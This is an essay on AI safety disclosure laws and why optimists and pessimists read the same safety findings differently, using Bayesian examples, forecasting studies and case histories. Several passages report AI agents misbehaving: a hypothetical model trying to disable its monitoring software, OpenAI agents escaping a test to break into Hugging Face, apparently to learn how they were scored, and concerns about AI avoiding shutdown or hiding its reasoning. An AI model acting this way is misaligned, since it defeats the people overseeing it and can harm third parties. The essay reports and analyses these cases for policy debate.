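Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI development is a bad idea. They expect research to continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restrict it, and they argue that powerful AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. MIRI's draft tries to address the first point by including China from the start. Winter and Bullock tell readers who still want a halt that such a treaty has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, while disclosure laws are already passing. They argue that these readers should therefore back disclosure and keep campaigning for a halt.

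When critics call its proposals unrealistic, MIRI replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis. That is true of some policies, but it gives pessimists no reason to oppose disclosure in the meantime. MIRI's own plan for reaching a treaty starts with countries tracking AI hardware and research at home and agreeing to "limited transparency and information sharing". Countries would then regularly tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs, and would negotiate limits only later.

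A halt campaigner has to decide how much effort to spend on disclosure. Dickens points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were not competing with any stronger bill, so endorsing them had almost no downside for an organization, except that it might confuse a few people about what the organization wanted. But working full-time on weak laws takes time that the same people could have spent on strong ones. Dickens is glad when weak laws pass but would rather work on strong ones himself, though he admits that his arguments for this are far from definitive.

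Other pessimists give disclosure a larger role in their plans. The experts in Transformer's article consider it an essential step because nobody outside a company can respond to a danger that only the company knows about. Aaronson thinks people who are serious about a problem should accept a useful measure even if they would prefer one that nobody is offering.

Companies may support disclosure for the opposite reason. Chater (2023), writing with Loewenstein, describes how corporations that oppose systemic reform have long promoted measures aimed at individuals, hoping that people will accept them as a genuine alternative. An AI developer that wanted to avoid licensing could promote disclosure laws in the same way.

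The carbon tax experiments suggest that pessimists could respond by saying publicly, whenever a disclosure law passes, that it does little by itself and that stricter rules should follow. But optimists who fear stricter rules do not want to hear this before voting for the law. A sponsor who needs both camps' votes will be tempted to tell optimists that disclosure is enough. If the public believes this too, the pessimists' fear that disclosure will displace stricter rules becomes more reasonable.

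## Why each camp expects disclosure to prove it right

Optimists and pessimists can vote for the same disclosure law with incompatible hopes, even if nobody misleads them. Optimists can sincerely expect the reports to calm pessimists, and pessimists can expect them to alarm optimists. Neither side has to be biased or arrogant, because both expectations follow from ordinary probability theory. But someone who wants evidence in order to change other people's minds may lose interest in it if those people aren't persuaded.

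### What evidence is worth to one person

The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the person making it sees some evidence first. Let *a* be an act, *e* a possible result of looking, and U(*a*) how well the act turns out. With E for the average over the possibilities,

value of information = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | e)] − maxₐ E(U(a))

The first term is the average payoff to someone who sees the result and then picks the best act. The second is the payoff to someone who picks now. In the earlier example of wild land that might contain a useful plant, these were 8 and 6, so finding out was worth 2.

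The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of free evidence is never negative. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof. Let g(e, a) be the probability of result *e* multiplied by the average payoff of act *a* when that result occurs. Good's theorem then reduces to

Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a)

On the left, the person chooses an act separately for each result, while on the right they must choose one act for all of them. Someone who can choose separately can still pick the same act every time, so they cannot do worse. If the same act is best whatever the result, the evidence has no value for their decision, even if it is interesting.

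Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of Good's argument in unpublished notes in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes another, neglected version that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem assumes that looking at something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a comedy film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. An AI developer that trains its next model to pass a published safety test creates a similar problem, because the test no longer measures what it did before. The theorem also assumes that people are certain they will respond to the evidence correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that without this certainty, it can be rational to refuse free and relevant evidence.

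### When other people see it too

Good's theorem concerns one person deciding alone, and it can fail when others react to the same evidence. Suppose two bidders know that a painting is worth $100 to each of them. Competition drives the price to $100, and the winner gains nothing. If neither knows what the painting is worth to the other, both bid less and the winner makes a profit. *When Curiosity Kills the Profits* reports an auction experiment in which bidders who lacked this information earned more than those who had it.

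*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information helps both players, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the other, or harms both. *The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) argued that such comparisons are usually between two different games. When the situations are compared within a single larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed cannot lose by it. But a publication duty informs everybody at once, and an optimist who finds a safety report unimportant can't stop a legislature from acting on it.

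### Expecting the other side to come round

Suppose two people disagree about how likely a danger is but agree on how likely each test result would be if the danger were real and if it were not. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) proves that each should expect the result, on average, to move the other's belief towards their own. Each should expect a larger movement from a more informative test.

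For example, take an optimist who puts the chance of danger at 5 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 60 percent. A test will produce either an alarming or a reassuring finding. Both agree that an alarming one has a probability of 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, an alarming finding would raise the optimist's estimate to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

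The table gives the other results, worked out in the same way.

| Finding | Its chance, according to the optimist | Its chance, according to the pessimist | Optimist's estimate of danger | Pessimist's estimate of danger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Alarming | 23% | 56% | 17% | 86% | 68 points |
| Reassuring | 77% | 44% | 1% | 27% | 26 points |

The pessimist thinks the optimist's estimate has a 56 percent chance of ending up at 17 percent and a 44 percent chance of ending up at 1 percent, so he expects it to rise, on average, to about 10 percent. By the same reasoning, she expects his to fall to about 41 percent. They would agree about how each will respond to either finding, but they disagree about how likely each finding is.

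Neither the optimist nor the pessimist expects disclosure to change their estimate on average. If the optimist averages her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, she gets exactly the 5 percent she started with. She must, because anyone who expects evidence to raise their estimate should raise it already.

More accurate tests make both sides more hopeful about each other. Accuracy is the chance that a test's finding is correct, whether or not the danger is real.

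| Accuracy of the test | Where the pessimist expects the optimist to end up | Where the optimist expects the pessimist to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 5% | 60% |
| 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 95% | 30% | 16% |
| 100% | 60% | 5% |

With a perfect test, each camp expects the other's estimate of the danger to end up, on average, equal to its own starting estimate. Kartik and colleagues show that the theorem always holds when there are only two possibilities, such as danger or no danger. With more than two, it needs extra conditions, including that stronger results consistently indicate greater danger.

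Both sides also expect to disagree less after the test. The gap between them starts at 55 percentage points, and the optimist expects it to shrink to about 36, while the pessimist expects about 50. An alarming finding, however, would widen it to 68 points. Such a finding multiplies each person's odds of danger by four, raising the optimist's from 1:19 to 4:19 and the pessimist's from 3:2 to 6:1. This adds more percentage points to the pessimist's estimate because it starts near the middle of the scale, while the optimist's starts near the bottom. If more alarming findings followed, the pessimist's estimate would have little room left to rise and the gap would narrow. After three in a row, the optimist would be at 77 percent and the pessimist at 99.

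People do seem to expect others to move toward their view, though less consistently than the theorem predicts. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked 202 people about factual statements, such as that the United States spent more than 10 percent of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. They told participants how likely an earlier group had thought a statement was to be true, and that the group had then received a hint that was right either 65 or 90 percent of the time. Participants who disagreed with the earlier group expected the weaker hint to move its estimate about 12 points closer to their own, and the stronger hint about 17.

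For politically charged statements, the quality of the hint made almost no difference to what people expected. If the same is true of AI, each camp may expect a vague disclosure law to vindicate it nearly as much as a demanding one would, and so have little reason to insist on good evidence. Another group in the experiment underestimated how far people would revise their beliefs after a given hint, so the camps may also give up too quickly on persuading each other.

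### Learning and persuading

Suppose the optimist and the pessimist would each support strict limits on AI if they thought the chance of danger was above 30 percent. That is the right threshold if limits do 30 units of harm whether or not the danger is real, and prevent 100 units of harm if it is.

The optimist opposes limits whether the finding leaves her estimate of the risk at 17 percent or 1 percent, so the value of information to her is zero. If she supports a law that would produce the finding, it must be to persuade other people. She sees a 77 percent chance of a reassuring finding, which would lower the pessimist's estimate to 27 percent and end his support for limits.

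The pessimist is in the opposite position. A reassuring finding would change his vote. Imposing limits at once scores −30, while waiting for the finding scores −28.8 on average by his own odds, so the finding is worth 1.2 to him. But he can't hope to change the optimist's vote, since even an alarming finding would leave her well below 30 percent.

Who stands to learn from disclosure depends on the probability each person starts with. A pessimist who started at 90 percent would still be at 69 percent after a reassuring finding, so he too would have nothing to learn. Dean Ball, who said he did not know whether developers could muddle through on alignment, could learn more than the optimist in the example. One way to tell what supporters of disclosure want is to ask which finding would change their vote, because those who cannot name one are hoping to persuade others.

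A disclosure law also produces more than one finding. Two alarming findings would raise the optimist's estimate that the danger is real to 46 percent, enough to make her support limits. She gives this only a 7 percent chance, but that chance makes the pair worth 1.1 to her, although the first alone is worth nothing. This assumes the findings are independent, which two reports from the same company using the same test would not be. One finding would be enough if it were nine times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, since that would raise her estimate to 32 percent.

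In practice, neither of them decides alone. Suppose a legislator with the deciding vote uses the same 30 percent threshold and interprets the finding correctly. Each camp can use its own odds to calculate how much better or worse things should turn out if the legislator sees the finding before voting.

| Legislator's initial estimate of danger | What the legislator does | Gain from disclosure, according to the optimist | Gain from disclosure, according to the pessimist |
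|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never imposes limits | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Imposes limits only after an alarming finding | −2.9 | +31.2 |
| 40% | Plans limits, but drops them after a reassuring finding | +22.1 | +1.2 |

The last row, where the legislator would otherwise impose strict limits, is the only one in which both camps gain. In the middle row, the optimist expects disclosure to make things worse, because a false alarm could lead to limits that nobody was planning. Optimists who distrust officials worry that officials will misread the reports. This legislator reads them correctly but starts with a higher estimate of the risk than the optimist does.

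An optimist of this kind should therefore support disclosure where something like SB 1047 might otherwise pass, and oppose it where legislators would leave AI alone. She could stop supporting it if strict limits became unlikely. A very confident pessimist, say at 90 percent, would want to keep the evidence from the legislator in the last row, because the evidence might lead him to drop limits he had already planned.

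The two people in the example can sincerely agree to disclosure and still be disappointed. After an alarming finding, the optimist sees that the pessimist has moved to 86 percent, when she had expected about 41, and he sees that she still opposes limits. He may accuse her of never having intended to take the evidence seriously, although she more than tripled her estimate, exactly as Bayes' rule requires. After a reassuring finding, he accepts that limits are no longer justified, and the optimist, whom he had hoped to alarm, is even less worried than before.

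Companies make a similar calculation when they decide whether to take a voluntary test. If good companies take it and bad ones don't, customers think well of every company that does, including the weakest of them, which knows it is worse than customers think. That company expects the test to lower their opinion towards its own, and a more accurate test to lower it further. Kartik and colleagues show that fewer companies therefore volunteer as tests become more accurate. This is an argument for making AI safety tests compulsory if they are meant to be informative.

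But a compulsory test can still be a poor one if the company designs it. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara find that someone who can choose how informative an experiment will be can benefit from that choice for almost any pair of differing starting beliefs.

### One report, two readings

So far, the optimist and the pessimist have agreed on what each finding would mean. Even then, a finding can widen the gap between them, but it can push them in opposite directions only if they disagree about what it means.

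Suppose a company reports that one of its models tried to switch off the software monitoring it and staff stopped it within an hour. The pessimist thinks such a report is four times as likely if the danger is real (0.8 against 0.2), because safe models don't attempt this. The optimist thinks it is twice as likely if the danger is not real (0.6 against 0.3), because she expects models to have faults and takes a quick catch as a sign that people can manage them. After the report, his probability that the danger is real rises from 60 percent to 86, while hers falls from 5 percent to 2.6. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Psychologists have found that people also judge evidence more favorably when it supports their views, but these two would diverge even without that bias.

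The two can no longer expect to win each other over, either. Given how she interprets such reports, the optimist thinks there is a 58.5 percent chance of seeing one. If she knows how the pessimist interprets them, she should expect him to end up, on average, at about 61 percent, slightly above where he started. He should expect her to stay at about 5 percent. Each would have good reason to expect to persuade the other only if they wrongly assumed that the other interpreted evidence as they did.

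More reports may not bring the two camps to agree. *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs* (Millner, Ollivier and Simon, 2014) cites a proof by Daron Acemoglu and others that people who update by Bayes' rule may not come to agree if they are unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether the quick catch was typical. The company could investigate this by planting a hundred fake attempts and reporting how many its staff noticed. Both would probably find 95 catches reassuring and 20 alarming. If they wrote down beforehand what each number would mean, it would be harder for either to reinterpret an unwelcome result. A law that requires only a description of each incident leaves both free to interpret it as they like.

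### Letting the other side try its policy

People sometimes support a policy because they expect it to fail. Hirsch (2016), in *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, models a superior and a subordinate who want the same outcome but disagree about which policy will produce it. The superior sometimes lets the subordinate try his preferred policy, even when she is sure it is wrong, because she expects its failure to persuade him. He also works harder when he gets his choice, which makes the outcome more informative because a failure can't be blamed on low effort.

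In a short article about this research, *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier* (2016), Hirsch argues, for example, that a mayor should let a police chief try body cameras even if the mayor doubts that they will work. Hirsch admits that the strategy can backfire. Many people speculated that John Boehner, then speaker of the House of Representatives, let Tea Party Republicans shut down the government to show them that it was futile, but the faction came out of it bolder.

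An optimist could accept a disclosure law for the same reason, expecting years of dull reports to persuade the pessimists. If she is right, the trial creates only some extra paperwork. A pessimist could accept a period of light regulation, hoping that alarming reports will persuade the optimists, but if he is right, the failure that persuades them might be the catastrophe itself. Hirsch thinks trials are impossible where the stakes are too high, the results are too hard to measure, or events move too fast. Many pessimists would say all three apply to AI. To persuade the optimists, they need failures small enough to survive, such as failed tests and near misses, which disclosure could reveal.

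The strategy also works only if the two sides want the same thing. Suppose the pessimist considers extinction so bad that he would impose limits at a 10 percent risk instead of 30. A reassuring finding would still lower his estimate to 27 percent, but he would go on supporting limits, and no evidence could resolve that difference in goals. Hirsch adds that people with different goals have a reason to sabotage a trial. A company that dislikes disclosure could publish useless reports and then cite them as proof that disclosure doesn't work.

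Effort can also distort a trial in the other direction. In the model of teamwork in *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025), people work harder early on when their colleagues have less faith in the technology they are using. AI developers surrounded by sceptics may likewise take unusual care with the first models they report on, so reports from the first few years could look better than later ones.

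Political parties may want evidence for a related reason. Millner and colleagues consider a green party and a brown party that both care about voters' welfare but disagree about how much damage pollution does. The party in power has a reason to choose policies that help settle the question, because its rival will then hold similar views if that rival wins the next election. In their example, this can mean polluting more, since the effects of larger emissions are easier to measure. Learning about AI by building more powerful systems faster would have the same drawback for pessimists, whereas disclosure gets more evidence from systems that companies are building anyway.

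The camps may want credit for having been right. Conservatives in China's Communist Party leadership could have blocked trials of market reform from the late 1970s, because any radical change needed consensus. Xie and Xie (2015) argue in *Machiavellian Experimentation* that the conservatives allowed the trials because they were confident the trials would fail and that they would gain power as a result. In their model, two people with opposite beliefs both agree to a trial if being proved right matters enough to them, while someone with a moderate view may veto it.

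Disclosure could produce the same pattern. Suppose a politician gains a point if the finding supports their camp and loses one if it doesn't. By their own odds, the optimist expects to gain 0.54 of a point and the pessimist 0.12. A milder pessimist, who puts the chance of danger at 40 percent, expects to lose 0.12 because even he thinks a reassuring finding is more likely than an alarming one. Yet with the 30 percent threshold, the finding is worth 8.8 to him as a guide to what to do, compared with 1.2 for the stronger pessimist and nothing for the optimist. If politics rewards people mainly for having been right, the milder pessimist has a reason to vote against disclosure even though he would make the best use of the evidence.

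## How the two camps have read the same findings

A safety finding can, in theory, bring optimists and pessimists closer together or push them further apart. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested which is more common by showing people with opposed views the same evidence, and there is now some history to draw on in AI as well.

### Mixed evidence and hardened views

The best-known experiment is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 students, half who supported the death penalty and half who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether executions deter murder. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with different laws. One study found a deterrent effect and the other did not, and the researchers varied which method gave which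 result. Students judged the study that supported their view to be the better one, whichever method it used. By the end, supporters said they had become more supportive, and opponents more opposed.

Later research has supported the first result better than the second. Lord and his colleagues had asked the students how much their views had changed, and people may be poor judges of that. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), Miller and colleagues also found people who said their views had hardened, but measurements of their attitudes before and after showed little hardening. For *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no backlash in any of them. If AI is similar, an unwelcome safety report would not make either camp more extreme, although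 members might well complain about the report's methods.

When people's views do diverge, bias isn't necessarily the reason. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) proved in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* that two people who follow Bayes' rule can become more confident in opposite conclusions after seeing the same evidence. This can happen if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as whether its source is honest, but not if it depends only on the disputed claim and they agree on how.

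Suppose an AI developer files a year of incident reports with nothing serious in them. The optimist and the pessimist from the earlier examples, who put the chance of danger at 5 and 60 percent, agree on how likely such a clean record would be in each of four situations:

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports everything | 20% | 80% |
| The company hides what it can | 90% | 60% |

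The bottom row assumes that a secretive company tries harder to hide serious problems than minor ones. The optimist is 90 percent sure that the company reports everything, so the clean record lowers her estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 1.8 percent. The pessimist thinks the chance of that is only 20 percent, so the same record raises his estimate from 60 percent to 64 percent. If an auditor then convinced both of them that the company reports everything, the pessimist's estimate would fall to 27 percent. This is a reason to combine reporting duties with outside checks, since a clean record alone may reassure only people who already thought the danger was low.

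### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The most thorough attempt to bring the two camps together took place in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The paper defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse so deep that the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

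Eleven of the participants were "skeptics": nine superforecasters, who had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

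| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small shift in the concerned group had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Each group could accurately list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

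Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250, and everyone made forecasts on the most promising. The best crux for bringing the groups' estimates closer together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

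Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found those abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If METR did not find them, Yael would worry less and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighting the two outcomes by their likelihood, the researchers expected the gap to narrow to about 21.5 points, so their best crux would close only about 5 percent of it.

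The table shows this crux and five others. Each figure is a group median, and the medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't always fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to the concerned and the skeptics | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe if it happens, and if not | Skeptics' estimate if it happens, and if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
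| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power, for example by hacking | 30%, 5% | 30%, 18% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The typical superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
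| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

Each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would not react if leading alignment researchers became less worried. A law requiring tests would not change either group's estimate, but the test results might. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more, which is encouraging for supporters of disclosure.

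The 5 percent figure is low partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1 percent, because then their estimate should already be higher. The researchers asked about each event separately, not about several alarming events in a row, which is the kind of evidence a disclosure law might produce over several years. There were only 22 participants, and many of their answers took ten minutes or less, so the exact rankings of the cruxes mean little.

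The groups agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in human well-being. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical skeptic by 2450. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Safety reports are unlikely to settle which view is better.

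Some of the skeptics nevertheless thought the risk was far too high. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity the same way they would to a 25 percent chance. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 can therefore support the same precaution, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on their agreeing about the probability.

Scholars in other fields also tend to keep their theories after working with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants in such projects said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said nobody's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over moral values.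 Evidence could therefore affect the disagreement if it addresses the causes in dispute.

### Checking the forecasters

Most of the cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but one already has. It covered a set of mathematics problems that included the Riemann hypothesis, which researchers proved with AI in November 2026. In 2023 the concerned group thought such a result less likely than the skeptics did, and said it would leave them slightly less worried than if it did not happen. The skeptics expected it to barely change how worried they were. By both groups' accounts, the proof should hardly affect their disagreement about extinction.

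The same institute ran a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, and its short-term questions provide another check. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up that September showed superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

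Both the skeptics and the concerned group underestimated progress. In the 2023 project, they gave almost the same chance, about 90 percent, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. They disagreed more about whether such AI would want to harm people, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Faster progress leaves society less time to respond, so it should count somewhat against the skeptics' view, but it doesn't answer those questions or mean that the skeptics should now defer to the concerned group.

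### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking, and set up Project Glasswing to let selected organizations use it to secure their systems. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it did not require Anthropic to restrict the model or say how many flaws it had found, so the most useful part of the disclosure was voluntary.

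The following month, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. He agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI is changing the job market slowly. He is much more worried about hacking and biological weapons because new models can turn out to have abilities that even their developers did not expect. In his view, this makes AI abnormal, so it may need extraordinary rules that keep dangerous products off the market.

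Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They did not dispute that language models had become better at finding flaws, but pointed out that automated tools, which anyone could download, had for years been doing this on a scale no person could match. Defenders had benefited most from these tools because they had better access to the systems they were testing. They also expected rivals to match the best models within months, so restricting release would gain little time. They wanted governments to use that time to secure hospitals, schools and power grids.

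They admitted that AI might give attackers the advantage for a while, as the first internet worms had, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what AI could do, but disagreed about whether restricting it would work and what the drawbacks would be. To resolve this, it would help to know how soon freely available models could do the same things as Mythos, and how quickly hospitals repaired the flaws that Anthropic's partners found. More tests of Mythos would not resolve it. A transparency mandate for developers would produce little evidence about repairs, because hospitals and software companies hold it.

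### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI also voluntarily published its account of how its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's law did not cover the incident, although the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to regulators.

Over the following weeks, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agents had reached four accounts and that security researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. No American law required OpenAI to let an outsider investigate.

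People drew very different conclusions from these facts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a very popular summary in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading, but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed much better ways to contain them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, took Seth's side in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). He thought Patel had mixed sound ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that readers couldn't separate them.

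Higgins (2026) went further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that the agents had not really hacked anything, that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly, and that frightened commentators had accepted the industry's own story about how powerful its products are. But it was still an attack even if the agents were poorly restricted, and one can reasonably ask both why the restrictions were poor and why the agents tried to break in.

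The longest response from the optimists came in September, when Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. It describes two communities talking past each other. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, which they expected to get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while security professionals mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Each community emphasized the cause that its own methods address.

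Kapoor and Narayanan sided mainly with the security professionals. They argued that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

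These are real changes. A year earlier, in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay, they had written that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that controlling AI without solving alignment did not seem "particularly hard". After the break-in, they called control an unsolved problem that needed urgent investment, and said policymakers should make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They had once warned that if their view was wrong, it would probably be entirely wrong, but they revised several parts of it and kept the rest.

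Kapoor and Narayanan also thought the incident supported one of their main claims, that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. The argument has some merit, but outsiders learn only about the agents that somebody catches, so any that hid their tracks well would be missing from the cases behind this conclusion.

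In the 2023 project, some concerned participants said they would become less worried if an evaluator discovered dangerous abilities by 2030, because the tests would have worked. Others said they would become more worried, because dangerous AI would then be closer than they had thought. Both reactions to the break-in make sense, and a fuller incident report would not show which is right unless it covered how the company noticed the agents and how easily it might have missed them.

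### A shared forecast that failed

The November 2025 joint essay in Asterisk included forecasts as well as policies. Its writers all expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". AI has since proved major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, so the third forecast failed more than two years early. The other two cannot be judged until 2029.

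Both camps made this mistake, but the *AI 2027* writers held the forecast less firmly. They had agreed "only barely" that AI able to do virtually everything people do would probably not arrive before 2029. Their middle estimates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, and each had recently moved his date two to four years later. In November 2026 their organization, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group has therefore responded to evidence in both directions, though this may frustrate readers who want a stable forecast.

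In September 2025, when many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, Kapoor and Narayanan told readers of their newsletter that the disappointment was no reason to adopt their view, and that an impressive new model would be no reason to reject it. They predict slow *effects*, because companies have to build products around a model and people have to reorganize their work before it changes much. To their credit, they made this argument when the news favored them. But the Asterisk forecast, which they had signed, was wrong about what AI could do. Their September 2026 reassessment came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't address the proof.

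The two camps also read evidence about the speed of adoption differently. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan stressed that this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. They expected the boldest users to set the pace, and cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind the hospitals that still avoid complex AI systems for predicting which patients will develop sepsis. Both camps can be right about medicine, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to approve it.

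### Agreeing in advance on what a finding would mean

The Asterisk writers began to say in advance what would prove them wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that their view will have failed if, within a decade, someone builds and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people do. That commitment is clear, but by the time anyone could apply it, it would be too late to help legislators much.

Benchmarks would give an earlier signal, but high scores will do little to show which camp is right, because both camps expect them. The writers agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan also think the tests measure the wrong things.

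The most promising crux is whether AI can speed up AI research so much that each generation quickly builds a better one. The AI Futures Project calls this the key point of disagreement, and wrote in 2025 that it expected this to begin within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan don't consider it a crux, because they think obstacles outside the laboratory would still limit AI's power. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does speed up research this much.

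To use this crux, the camps would need to agree on a number. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to do a gradually increasing share of the research. The AI Futures Project also expects a continuous increase, but a much steeper one. A report that AI now does more of a company's research than last year would therefore fit both views. A report that AI had made the company's progress five times faster would fit only the AI Futures Project's view, if the two sides had agreed beforehand on how to measure progress.

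Vague wording causes similar trouble. One skeptic in the 2023 project pointed out that an evaluator might find only a very weak form of the abilities in METR's question. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that people imagined different events when they answered. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a pessimist may picture a system defying governments, while an optimist may picture a program that technically meets the definition.

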